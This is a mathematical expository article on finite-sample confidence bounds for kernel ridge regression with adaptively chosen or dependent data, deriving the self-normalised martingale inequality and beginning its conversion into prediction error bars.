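# Finite-sample confidence bounds for kernel ridge regression on non-i.i.d. data

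## Kernel ridge regression and what a finite-sample bound promises

Kernel ridge regression estimates an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. It fits a smooth function that passes reasonably close to the data, and a single number controls the balance between smoothness and closeness. Spatial statisticians call the same predictor Kriging, and machine-learning researchers often know it as Gaussian process regression. Engineers use it to learn how a robot responds to commands, or to search for good machine settings when every trial is expensive.

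Many of these uses need more than a prediction. To keep a robot arm safely away from a person, a controller needs a limit on how far the real motion may be from the predicted one, and that limit must hold with only the forty measurements available. A finite-sample confidence bound is an error bar that can be computed from the data and a few stated assumptions, and that holds at the actual sample size with a stated probability. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) traces the first such bound for kernel ridge regression to a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. The learner uses earlier rewards to choose the next option, which breaks the assumption in much of classical statistics that the data are independent and identically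 distributed (i.i.d.).

The data are t points, each consisting of an input x_i and an output y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i, where f* is the unknown function and ε_i is noise.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that scores how similar two inputs are. The squared exponential kernel is a standard example:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / γ²).

It equals 1 when the inputs coincide, about 0.37 when they lie a distance γ apart and about 0.02 at distance 2γ. The constant γ, called the bandwidth, therefore sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Any kernel must be symmetric, and the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(x_i, x_j) must be nonnegative for any points x_1, …, x_t and any numbers c_1, …, c_t. The kernel matrix K_t has entries k(x_i, x_j).

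Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains all weighted sums of the functions k(·, z) with centres z, together with the limits of such sums. With the squared exponential kernel, the weighted sums are made of bell-shaped bumps of equal width, upright or inverted. The squared RKHS norm of a sum with weights c_i and centres z_i is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(z_i, z_j), so a single bump of height 3 has norm 3.

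The norm measures roughness as well as size. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives the squared norm as a constant times the integral of |F(ω)|² exp(γ²ω²/4), where F(ω) is the component of the function at frequency ω. With γ = 1, the exponential factor is about 2.7 at frequency 2 and about 8,100 at frequency 6. A function with a sharp corner has too much high-frequency content for the integral to be finite, so it lies outside the space.

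The space is useful for error bars because of the reproducing property, which states that f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a bound on the norm of f then also bounds its values. If ‖f*‖ ≤ B and k is the squared exponential kernel, then |f*(x)| ≤ B everywhere, and f* can change by at most 0.14B between two inputs a tenth of a bandwidth apart. A theorem can therefore constrain f* at inputs where nobody has measured it. But the user must supply B beforehand, and this is often the hardest assumption to defend.

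### The prediction and its width

Kernel ridge regression picks the function f in the RKHS that minimises

Σᵢ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the regularisation constant λ > 0 is the price of complexity. The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, yet the answer takes only linear algebra. Split any candidate f into a weighted sum of k(·, x_1), …, k(·, x_t) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every x_i, so it leaves the fit unchanged and only adds to the norm. The minimiser therefore has no remainder, a fact known as the representer theorem, and takes the form Σᵢ αᵢk(·, x_i).

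Putting this form into the objective leaves an ordinary quadratic problem in the vector α. Setting its gradient to zero gives K_t(K_t + λI)α = K_t y, which α = (K_t + λI)⁻¹y solves. Write k_t(x) for the vector of similarities k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_t). The prediction is then

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y.

(Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their λ is this one divided by t.)

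The same formula, regrouped, is a weighted sum of the outputs: μ_t(x) = h_t(x)ᵀy, with weights h_t(x) = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x). The weights depend on the inputs, the kernel and λ, and the outputs do not enter them. Neither do they enter the predictive width,

s_t(x) = √( k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x) ),

which is small near the data and large far away. Take one measurement, y_1 = 2, with the squared exponential kernel and λ = 0.1. At x_1 itself the prediction is 1.82 and the width 0.30. At distance γ the prediction has fallen to 0.67 and the width has risen to 0.94. At distance 2γ the prediction is 0.03 and the width is practically 1, its value before any data arrived.

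To see what s_t(x) measures, split the error of the prediction into two parts:

f*(x) − μ_t(x) = [ f*(x) − Σᵢ hᵢ f*(x_i) ] − Σᵢ hᵢ ε_i,

where hᵢ is the i-th entry of h_t(x). The bracket is the error that would remain with noise-free measurements. It comes from gaps in the data and from the shrinkage that λ causes. The reproducing property and Cauchy–Schwarz bound it by B√(s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖²), which is at most B·s_t(x). So the predictive width caps the noise-free error for any function of norm one. The sum Σᵢ hᵢε_i is noise that leaks into the prediction, and it is here that the probability, and the trouble with dependent data, comes in.

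Gaussian process regression gives the same two formulas from Bayesian assumptions. It assumes that f* is a random function whose values at any inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance k(x, x'), and that the noise is independent Gaussian with variance λ. Conditioning on the outputs gives a Gaussian distribution for f*(x) with mean μ_t(x) and variance s_t(x)². Kanagawa and colleagues explain the match geometrically. Both methods project the unknown value f*(x) onto what the data can express, and the kernel defines the lengths and angles, as covariances in Gaussian process regression and as RKHS inner products in kernel ridge regression.

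The assumptions behind the two methods still differ. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential kernel, a random draw from the Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Applying the Bayesian probabilities to a fixed f* of norm at most B therefore requires a separate proof.

### The guarantee as a formula

The bound that the theorems aim for reads

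P[ |f*(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ η_t(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here f* is fixed, and the probability is over the noise and any inputs it has influenced. The user can compute the error bar η_t(x) at step t from the data, the kernel, λ, the norm bound B, the noise level σ and the tolerated failure probability δ. In the best-known theorems it is a multiple of s_t(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error bars are correct simultaneously at every input and every step of the run. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, call such bounds anytime-valid.

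A pointwise bound guarantees that, for each x and each t, the error bar is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. A uniform bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bars are correct for all x and t at once. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) states both because its proof starts from the pointwise version. The difference matters when someone uses the bars to choose. Suppose an engineer compares 100 settings with pointwise 95% bars and picks the one whose bar looks best. About five bars may be wrong, and a setting whose bar is wrong in its favor is more likely to be picked.

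Repeated checking over time causes a similar problem. If an analyst averages i.i.d. observations and recomputes a 95% interval after each one, the interval is certain to miss the true mean at some step if the data never stop. Teutsch and colleagues fix both problems by dividing δ among the time steps and a grid of inputs, then adding a small term for the space between grid points, which makes the error bars wider.

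A bound on average error instead limits the mean of (f*(x) − μ_t(x))² over inputs drawn from some distribution. For a function with β degrees of smoothness in d dimensions, this mean shrinks at best like t^(−2β/(2β+d)) (reviewed by Kanagawa and colleagues). The constant in front is unspecified, so the rate gives no error bar at t = 40. A small average can also hide a large error at a particular input, since an error of 1 on a hundredth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere averages to 0.01. And an average needs a distribution of inputs, which may not exist when a person or an algorithm picks them. For this reason, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) drop the reliance on such a distribution in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, where they look for the inputs at which two processes differ.

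An asymptotic interval gives an upper and a lower limit at each x, but its coverage only approaches 1 − δ as t goes to infinity. At any given t, the coverage may be far from 1 − δ, and the theorem doesn't bound the difference.

### Why one predictive width is not enough

Plots of Gaussian process regression usually show a shaded band extending one or two predictive widths to each side of the prediction. Since s_t(x) does not depend on the outputs, the band is as wide for f* as for a function ten times as large. If f* is a single bump of height 3 in a region without data, the prediction there is close to 0 and the one-width band runs from −1 to 1, so it misses the peak. Under the Bayesian model, the one-width band contains f*(x) with probability 68% when f* is a draw from the Gaussian process, but this probability applies to one input at a time and is averaged over many possible functions.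 Robust control needs a set that contains the one true system, so *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) rejects the direct use of the Bayesian posterior and builds the set using the RKHS norm.

Practitioners often multiply the width by a constant such as 2 or 3, a practice Fiedler and colleagues found across the literature on learning-based control. They object that using a constant loses every guarantee based on the original theorems, in which the multiplier grows with the number of measurements. It grows because it depends not only on B, σ and δ but also on the maximum information gain, the most that any t measurements could reveal about the function. They also see no principled way to derive a constant from properties of the real system, whereas each ingredient of the theorems has a clear meaning.

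*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also shows this problem in experiments with algorithms of the SafeOpt family, which search for the best input while trying only inputs that are safe according to the error bars. The test function came from an RKHS, and the safety limit lay 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean. With heuristic multipliers, the algorithm could violate the limit. The example is artificial and does not show how often this happens in practice, but tuning the multiplier by trial and error would risk the accidents that the safety limit is meant to prevent.

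### What i.i.d. data make possible

The textbook bound on the noise term Σᵢ hᵢε_i applies when the inputs are fixed, so that the weights are constants, and the ε_i are independent, mean-zero and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A weighted sum of such variables is also sub-Gaussian, with σ‖h_t(x)‖ in place of σ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the noise term is at most σ‖h_t(x)‖√(2 log(2/δ)) in absolute value. Adding B·s_t(x) for the noise-free error gives a valid pointwise error bar.

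With i.i.d. data, one can also estimate the size of the bar from the data. *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference* (Singh and Vijaykumar, 2023) constructs bands that cover f* at all inputs simultaneously, without requiring the user to enter a value for B. It uses a bootstrap to simulate the error of the estimate by randomly reweighting the residuals, the differences between the outputs and the fitted values. The random weights make each data point enter through its difference from another, which cancels any bias common to all the points. The largest simulated error over all inputs, relative to an estimated standard error, sets the width of the band. Each bootstrap round reuses the matrix inverse from the original fit, so the extra computation is modest.

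The theory behind the bands includes a finite-sample guarantee for a slightly enlarged confidence set. It requires i.i.d. pairs (x_i, y_i), bounded errors, an f* smoother than a typical member of the RKHS, and inputs that vary mostly along a few directions. Under these conditions, Singh and Vijaykumar prove that the enlarged set contains f* with probability at least 1 − α − 3η, where 1 − α is the nominal level and η is the probability they allow for failures of the Gaussian approximation. How much the set must be enlarged depends on the bias and on the quality of that approximation, neither of which a user can observe directly from the data. The guarantee also covers only one sample size at a time.

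In simulations with a known smooth function and λ near its recommended value, nominal 95% bands covered the whole function in 96.4% of 500 repetitions with 50 data points and in 97.4% with 1,000 data points. With 500 data points and λ about four times the recommended value, coverage fell to 83.6%.

### Four ways the data can fail to be i.i.d.

Bandit theory was developed for adaptively chosen inputs, and Flynn and Reeb let each x_t depend on all earlier inputs and outputs. The first step of the textbook argument then fails because the weights are no longer constants. The weight on ε_1, for example, depends on all later inputs, which were chosen after y_1 was observed. Suppose the true value is 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance. An experimenter measures once, measures again only if the result was +1, and reports the average. The expected average is 0.5 after a first +1 and −1 after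 a first −1. The expected report is therefore −0.25, although the noise in each measurement has mean zero given everything that came before it. Flynn and Reeb assume only this property and sub-Gaussian tails, so their bounds need no further independence.

Correlated noise breaks a different step. The inputs may be fixed in advance, but the errors share a cause, such as a sensor that drifts with temperature. The spread of the weighted sum then depends on all the covariances between errors, not on ‖h_t(x)‖ alone. With 100 measurements of one quantity, noise of standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors, the average has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.10 if the errors were independent. The bootstrap of Singh and Vijaykumar would also fail, because its random weights are nearly independent of one another and so erase the correlation from the simulated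 errors. Unlike the noise in a bandit problem, correlated noise can also be partly predictable from earlier errors, and it then violates the condition that Flynn and Reeb rely on.

Dependence in a time series often fades over time. Today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's but almost useless for predicting next year's. This property is called mixing when the rate of fading is known. Dependent data of this kind carry less information than the same number of independent observations. If successive values have correlation 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, 1,900 observations fix the mean about as well as 100 independent ones. Arguments that treat the pairs (x_i, y_i) as independent draws from one distribution therefore overstate the sample size, and this affects bounds on average error as much as the bands of Singh and Vijaykumar. The bound on the noise term can still hold,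 though. When f* maps the current state of a system to the next and fresh noise arrives at each step, the inputs depend on past noise much as they do in a bandit problem, and the same condition on the noise holds. This argument no longer applies if the noise is itself dependent over time.

For some errors, such as rounding, an unmodelled force or deliberate manipulation, we may know only a limit on their size, |ε_i| ≤ m, and no probability law. The probabilistic steps of the textbook argument then no longer apply. In the worst case, the sign of the error matches the sign of its weight at every data point, and the total error is m·Σᵢ|hᵢ|. Averaging may not reduce such errors. If a thermometer rounds down to whole degrees and the true temperature is 20.9, it reads 20 every time, so the average of a thousand readings is no more accurate than one. Flynn and Reeb contrast this with their own setting,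 where random errors average out and the bounds converge to f*, which bounds for deterministic errors do not. Teutsch and colleagues add that bounds for deterministic errors tend to be overly cautious. However, these bounds hold with certainty, with no δ, and they cover errors that no noise model describes.

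## The martingale inequality that replaces independence

When past results choose the inputs, the weights in the noise term Σᵢ hᵢε_i depend on the noise, and the textbook bound fails. The remedy starts from a quantity that contains no weights:

S_t = Σᵢ ε_i k(x_i, ·).

With the squared exponential kernel, S_t is a sum of bumps, one centered at each input, with height equal to the error there. Let V_t be the operator that maps a function g to Σᵢ g(x_i)k(x_i, ·), which is the sum of the outer products of the functions k(x_i, ·) with themselves. The noise term at x is the value of (V_t + λI)⁻¹S_t at x, so one bound on S_t controls the noise term at every x.

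Such a bound must allow for the amount of data, since a hundred errors at one input usually add up to more than two errors do. V_t keeps this count for each direction in the RKHS. For any function g, the reproducing property gives

⟨g, S_t⟩ = Σᵢ ε_i g(x_i) and ⟨g, V_t g⟩ = Σᵢ g(x_i)²,

which are the noise accumulated in the direction g and the amount of data there. Now write Q_t = ⟨S_t, (V_t + λI)⁻¹S_t⟩ for the squared norm of S_t weighted by (V_t + λI)⁻¹. The self-normalised inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

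Q_t ≤ σ²[ ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ] for all t ≥ 1.

The inequality is called self-normalized because it involves dividing by V_t, which is random because the inputs are. Student's t-statistic is an early example of a self-normalized quantity, since it divides a sample mean by an estimate of its standard error.

### Fair games and Ville's inequality

A filtration is a growing record of what an observer knows. Here F_{i−1} contains everything known just before the i-th error occurs, namely the first i − 1 inputs and outputs and the input x_i. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the record, equals the current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the current one, as in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler.

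The running sum of the errors is a martingale, because each error has mean zero given the record. Stopping early does not change this. In the earlier example, the experimenter takes a second reading only if the first error was +1. The average of the readings is biased because the number of readings depends on the noise. The sum of the errors still has expected value zero, because the error in the optional second reading is zero on average. The proof therefore works with sums and normalises only at the end.

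Ville's inequality concerns a supermartingale M_t that starts at 1 and never becomes negative:

P[ M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t ] ≤ δ.

A gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Stopping cannot make the game favourable, so the expected wealth stays at or below $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were above 5%, that outcome alone would push the expectation above $1. The same argument limits the chance of reaching $C to 1/C. This limit cannot be lowered in general, since someone who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin reaches $32 with probability exactly 1/32.

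Ville's inequality gives the limit δ for all t simultaneously, whereas Markov's inequality gives it only for a single t fixed in advance. The final bound is therefore time-uniform without dividing δ among the steps.

### One direction at a time

Fix a function g in the RKHS before any data arrive. The noise condition says that, for every real number γ,

E[ exp(γε_i) | F_{i−1} ] ≤ exp(γ²σ²/2).

Consider the factor

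D_i = exp( ε_i g(x_i)/σ − g(x_i)²/2 ).

Given F_{i−1}, the input x_i is known, so g(x_i) is an ordinary number. Setting γ = g(x_i)/σ in the noise condition shows that the expected value of D_i is at most 1. Multiplying the factors gives

M_t(g) = D_1 D_2 ⋯ D_t = exp( ⟨g, S_t⟩/σ − ½⟨g, V_t g⟩ ),

which starts at 1, is always positive and grows by a factor whose expected value, given the record, is at most 1. It is therefore a supermartingale. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove this as a lemma and call it standard.

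This is the only step that depends on how the inputs arise, and it requires that x_i be fixed before ε_i occurs. Suppose that the errors are +1 or −1 with equal chance, that σ = 1 and that g equals 1 everywhere. If a laboratory deletes every reading with error −1, whether an input is kept depends on its own error. Each kept reading contributes a factor e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65 and each deleted one a factor 1, so the average factor is 1.32. After 20 rounds the expected product is about 275, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Using earlier results to decide whether to take a reading does not cause this problem.

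The inputs need not be independent. The rule that picks x_i may depend on all earlier outputs, random draws or an adversary's choices, provided that the noise condition holds given all that information. The errors need not be independent or identically distributed either, and their spread may vary with the input or past results as long as σ bounds it. But if the record predicts a nonzero mean for an error, as with a drifting sensor, the factor can have an expected value above 1.

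The inputs may even be earlier outputs. De la Peña, Klass and Lai (2007), in *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes*, treat the series Y_n = αY_{n−1} + ε_n, with Y_0 = 0 and independent standard Gaussian errors. The least-squares estimate of α has error ΣY_{j−1}ε_j / ΣY²_{j−1}. Every input Y_{j−1} contains all the earlier noise, yet it is known before ε_j arrives, so the same exponential is a martingale. From this they derive that, for a given n, there is at most a 2exp(−x²z/2) probability that ΣY²_{j−1} is at least z and the estimate misses α by more than x. For x = 0.3 and z = 100, this bound is about 2%.

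### Averaging over all directions

For one fixed g, Ville's inequality bounds the noise in that direction, but the prediction error involves a direction that depends on the data. A bound on the expected maximum of M_t(g) over g would finish the proof. When V_t is invertible, this maximum is exp(⟨S_t, V_t⁻¹S_t⟩/(2σ²)). The supermartingale property does not bound its expectation, because the property holds only for a g fixed in advance. For example, with a single standard Gaussian error ε and g(x_1) free to vary, the maximum is exp(ε²/2), reached at g(x_1) = ε, and its expectation is infinite.

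The solution is the method of mixtures, which de la Peña and colleagues call pseudo-maximization. It replaces the maximum over g with an average whose weights are fixed before the data arrive. Because the weights are fixed, the average of the supermartingales M_t(g) is again a supermartingale. In gambling terms, M_t(g) is the wealth of someone who bets on the direction g, and the method spreads the initial dollar over all directions, so that some of the money is near whichever direction turns out best.

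Suppose for now that the RKHS has a finite dimension d. Use Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction. The averaged supermartingale is

M_t = (λ/2π)^(d/2) ∫ exp( ⟨g, S_t⟩/σ − ½⟨g, V_t g⟩ − ½λ‖g‖² ) dg.

Write A_t = V_t + λI and ĝ_t = A_t⁻¹S_t/σ. Completing the square turns the exponent into

Q_t/(2σ²) − ½⟨g − ĝ_t, A_t(g − ĝ_t)⟩.

The part with Q_t does not depend on g and moves outside the integral. What remains is a Gaussian bell centred at ĝ_t, whose integral is (2π)^(d/2) det(A_t)^(−1/2). Hence

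M_t = det(I + V_t/λ)^(−1/2) exp( Q_t/(2σ²) ).

By Ville's inequality, M_t stays below 1/δ for all t with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and multiplying by 2σ² gives

Q_t ≤ σ²[ ln det(I + V_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ].

The operator V_t and the matrix K_t have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so det(I + V_t/λ) = det(I + K_t/λ), which gives the inequality stated at the start. For the single Gaussian error above, with k(x_1, x_1) = λ = 1, the averaged quantity is exp(ε²/4)/√2, which has expected value 1.

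The determinant appears in the bound because the direction of the noise is not known in advance, so the initial dollar is spread over many directions. As data accumulate, that direction becomes more sharply defined, and a smaller share of the dollar is bet close enough to it to profit. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain.

Q_t equals εᵀK_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε, where ε is the vector of errors and K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε is what kernel ridge regression would fit if the outputs were pure noise. The inequality therefore limits how well the method can fit noise. If the inputs are fixed and the errors are independent with variance σ², the expected value of Q_t is σ²Σⱼ κⱼ/(κⱼ + λ), where the κⱼ are the eigenvalues of K_t. The determinant term, σ²Σⱼ ln(1 + κⱼ/λ), is at least as large as this expected value.

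### Infinitely many directions

The averaging step fails for the squared exponential kernel because its RKHS has infinitely many dimensions. A random g with variance 1/λ in each of infinitely many perpendicular directions would have infinite squared length with probability one, so the Gaussian weights do not exist. Restricting g to combinations of k(x_1, ·), …, k(x_t, ·) does not help, because those functions depend on the data and the weights must not.

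Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), in *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, first proves the inequality for Gaussian weights whose variances have a finite sum. This excludes equal variances, and therefore the regularizer λI used in ridge regression. He then takes a sequence of finite-sum variances that converges to equal variances and shows that the probability bound still holds in the limit.

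Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) give a more elementary argument in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*. (GP-UCB is a bandit algorithm that always tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound.) They take an orthonormal basis of the RKHS and project everything onto its first N functions. The finite-dimensional proof then gives a supermartingale M_t^(N) for each N. Only the t functions k(x_i, ·) matter at a given t. Each has finite norm, so the part outside the first N directions vanishes as N grows, and M_t^(N) converges to the formula for M_t above.

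It remains to show that the limit M_t is a supermartingale. By Fatou's lemma, the expected value of a limit of nonnegative quantities is at most the lower limit of their expected values, so the expected value of M_t given the record is at most M_{t−1}. Ville's inequality then completes the proof. The bound contains neither N nor a separate term for the dimension of the space, and the user needs only the determinant of a t × t matrix.

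*Sequential operator learning under dependent data* (2026) also uses finite-rank approximations, extending the inequality to errors that are elements of a Hilbert space, such as when each measurement is a whole curve. Setting each error to ε_i k(x_i, ·) recovers the inequality for scalar outputs.

### A worked case: the sum of 100 errors

Take the constant kernel k(x, x') = 1, so that the unknown function is a constant, and set λ = σ = 1. S_t is then the running sum of the errors, V_t is the number t, and det(I + K_t) is t + 1. The inequality becomes

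(ε_1 + … + ε_t)² ≤ (t + 1)[ ln(t + 1) + 2 ln(1/δ) ].

For t = 100 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 101 × (4.62 + 5.99) ≈ 1,071, so the sum of the errors is at most about 32.7 in absolute value. For Gaussian errors and a single test at a sample size fixed in advance, the 95% limit would be 1.96 × √100 = 19.6.

| Number of errors | Single test at a fixed size (Gaussian errors) | Limit valid at all sizes at once |
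|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 390 |

Only part of the gap comes from covering all sample sizes. A single test at t = 100 that assumes only sub-Gaussian errors has a limit of √(200 ln 40) ≈ 27.2. The increase from 19.6 to 27.2 comes from not knowing the exact distribution, and the increase from 27.2 to 32.7 comes from covering all the other values of t. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the sum exceeds 32.7 at t = 100 in only about 0.1% of runs. The rest of the 5% allowance covers failures at other times.

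Dividing δ among the steps gives a larger limit. Abbasi-Yadkori compares his limit with the one from dividing δ equally over a known number of steps, which is √(2t ln(2t/δ)) when every step yields a reading. At t = 100 this is 40.7, and it holds only through the hundredth reading. He also cites a sharper method by Garivier and Moulines that splits the time axis into blocks of growing length. Its one-sided limit is 35.6 at t = 100 and grows more slowly than the mixture limit, so it becomes the smaller of the two after a few thousand readings. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem on how far sums of independent errors stray, implies that no limit that holds at all times can stay at a constant multiple of √t.

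The experimenter may also decide before each round, based on all earlier readings, whether to take another. Only rounds with a reading contribute to V_t, so the same formula holds with the number of readings N in place of t. A run with 100 readings over 10,000 rounds still has the limit 32.7, whereas dividing δ over all the rounds would raise it to 50.8.

When two inputs are so far apart that the kernel between them is practically zero, the inequality scales each input's error sum separately. Suppose k(x, x) = 1, the first input has 100 readings and the second has 4, and their errors sum to a and b. Then a²/101 + b²/5 is at most ln(101 × 5) + 2 ln 20 ≈ 12.2. This allows |a| up to 35.1 and |b| up to 7.8, though not both at once. An ordinary norm would weight the two sums equally, even though an error sum of 30 is unremarkable over 100 readings and a sign of trouble over 4.

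The constant λ determines the values of t at which the limit is tight. In the constant-kernel case, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the limit at t = 100 from 32.7 to 30.4 but raises it at t = 1 from 3.7 to 8.2. The user must fix λ before seeing the data because it sets the weights of the average. It is also the regularisation constant of the regression, so changing it alters the prediction.

### How the inequality reached kernel regression

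Robbins and Siegmund used the method of mixtures in 1970 to find the probability that a Brownian motion ever crosses a given boundary. The formula for one dimension was in print by 2004. De la Peña, Klass and Lai (2004), in *Self-normalized processes*, take a pair of random variables A and B that satisfy E exp(gA − g²B²/2) ≤ 1 for every real g, average over Gaussian g and obtain

E[ √(λ/(B² + λ)) exp( A²/(2(B² + λ)) ) ] ≤ 1.

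With A = S_t/σ and B² = V_t, the quantity inside the expectation is M_t for a single direction. The same paper contains a result for vector-valued processes in continuous time. Chugg and Ramdas (2026), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, therefore credit it with the determinant bound. It appeared well before the 2011 paper that most of the literature cites.

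In a 2011 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues brought the inequality to online least squares, with a short, self-contained proof in discrete time. It was a large improvement over earlier tools. For comparison, they quote a bound that can essentially be extracted from work by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis the year before. For 100 errors, that bound limits the sum to about 520, and it holds for only one sample size. This is vacuous for errors of +1 or −1, because 100 of them can never sum to more than 100.

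Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 thesis extended the result to infinite-dimensional spaces, but researchers on kernel bandits largely overlooked it. They instead used a 2017 bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan derived by averaging twice. This bound adds a constant η > 0 to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and agrees with the inequality above when λ = 1 and η approaches zero. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that Abbasi-Yadkori's form is easier to use because λ appears in it simply and can be tuned to the kernel. They had also found the inequality independently, and rewrote their paper to credit the thesis after two colleagues pointed it out.

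### Proofs that avoid the integral

The Gaussian integral has a closed form only because the exponential bound holds for every g, however large. A variational proof, also called PAC-Bayesian after a branch of learning theory that bounds the error of randomised predictors, replaces the integral by an optimisation. It rests on an identity of Donsker and Varadhan. For a fixed distribution π and a function Z,

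ln ∫ exp(Z(g)) dπ(g) = sup over ρ of { average of Z under ρ − KL(ρ‖π) }.

Here ρ ranges over all probability distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ is from π. We set Z(g) = ln M_t(g) and let π be the Gaussian weights from before. By Ville's inequality, the left-hand side is at most ln(1/δ) for all t simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. On that event, the expression in braces is also at most ln(1/δ) for every ρ, including a ρ chosen after seeing the data. Choosing after seeing the data invalidated the direct maximisation, but it is allowed here because the bound includes the divergence.

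Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, takes ρ to be the Gaussian with mean ĝ_t and covariance (V_t + λI)⁻¹. The average of Z minus the divergence then equals Q_t/(2σ²) − ½ ln det(I + V_t/λ), the same expression as before, because this ρ attains the supremum. Chugg and Ramdas make the same choice and also recover the bound with identical constants. They present it as a demonstration of the method, not as a new result.

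The two proofs work equally well for sub-Gaussian noise. The variational one becomes useful when the exponential bound holds only for small g, as in inequalities that use the noise's actual variance instead of the upper bound σ². The average must then run over a bounded region, where the Gaussian integral has no convenient closed form. Ziemann instead uses uniform distributions on ellipsoids, and the divergence between them is the logarithm of a ratio of volumes. The general theorem of Chugg and Ramdas covers more cases, but for sub-Gaussian noise its limit on Q_t is at least twice as large as the original, even if its free parameter is chosen with hindsight. That limit is also vacuous until the data cover every dimension of the space, which finitely many points cannot do in an infinite-dimensional RKHS.

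Another proof starts from online regression, in which a forecaster predicts each value before seeing it. Let p_i be a forecast of the error ε_i made from the record F_{i−1}. Suppose that the forecaster's total squared loss exceeds the smallest value of Σᵢ(g(x_i) − ε_i)² + λ‖g‖² over all g by at most R_t, a quantity known as the regret. That smallest value is Σᵢ ε_i² − Q_t, so rearranging gives

Q_t ≤ R_t + 2Σᵢ p_iε_i − Σᵢ p_i².

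Each forecast p_i is known before the error ε_i, so exp((2Σᵢ p_iε_i − Σᵢ p_i²)/(2σ²)) is a supermartingale by the same reasoning as for M_t(g). Ville's inequality then gives Q_t ≤ R_t + 2σ² ln(1/δ) for all t. The regret R_t replaces the determinant term, and any forecaster with a provable regret bound yields such an inequality. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) applies this reduction to linear regression. Under an additional smoothness assumption, its bound needs neither the term λI in the normalisation nor an explicit limit on the size of the inputs.

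## Turning the inequality into an error bar for predictions

The self-normalised inequality bounds Q_t, the size of the accumulated noise S_t relative to the data collected, but a user of kernel ridge regression needs a bound on the prediction error |f*(x) − μ_t(x)|. Abbasi-Yadkori derived the second bound from the first in a few lines of algebra, in the same 2012 thesis that extended the inequality to infinite dimensions. Most later error bars have the same form as his, the prediction plus or minus a multiple of s_t(x), and differ in the multiplier.

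### From accumulated noise to prediction error

Write A_t = V_t + λI, as before. Since y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i, the sum Σᵢ y_i k(x_i, ·) equals V_t f* + S_t, and kernel ridge regression applies A_t⁻¹ to it:

μ_t = A_t⁻¹(V_t f* + S_t).

Replacing V_t by A_t − λI and rearranging gives

f* − μ_t = λA_t⁻¹f* − A_t⁻¹S_t.

The term λA_t⁻¹f* is the bias caused by the penalty λ. In a direction where V_t has the value v, the fit loses a fraction λ/(v + λ) of f*. With λ = 0.25, it loses an eighth when v = 1.75 and everything when v = 0, where there are no data. The term A_t⁻¹S_t is the error that noise adds to the prediction.

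To get the error at x, take the inner product of both sides with k(x, ·). Now apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with lengths weighted by A_t⁻¹, so that ‖g‖_A⁻¹ stands for √⟨g, A_t⁻¹g⟩:

|f*(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ ‖k(x, ·)‖_A⁻¹ · ( λ‖f*‖_A⁻¹ + ‖S_t‖_A⁻¹ ).

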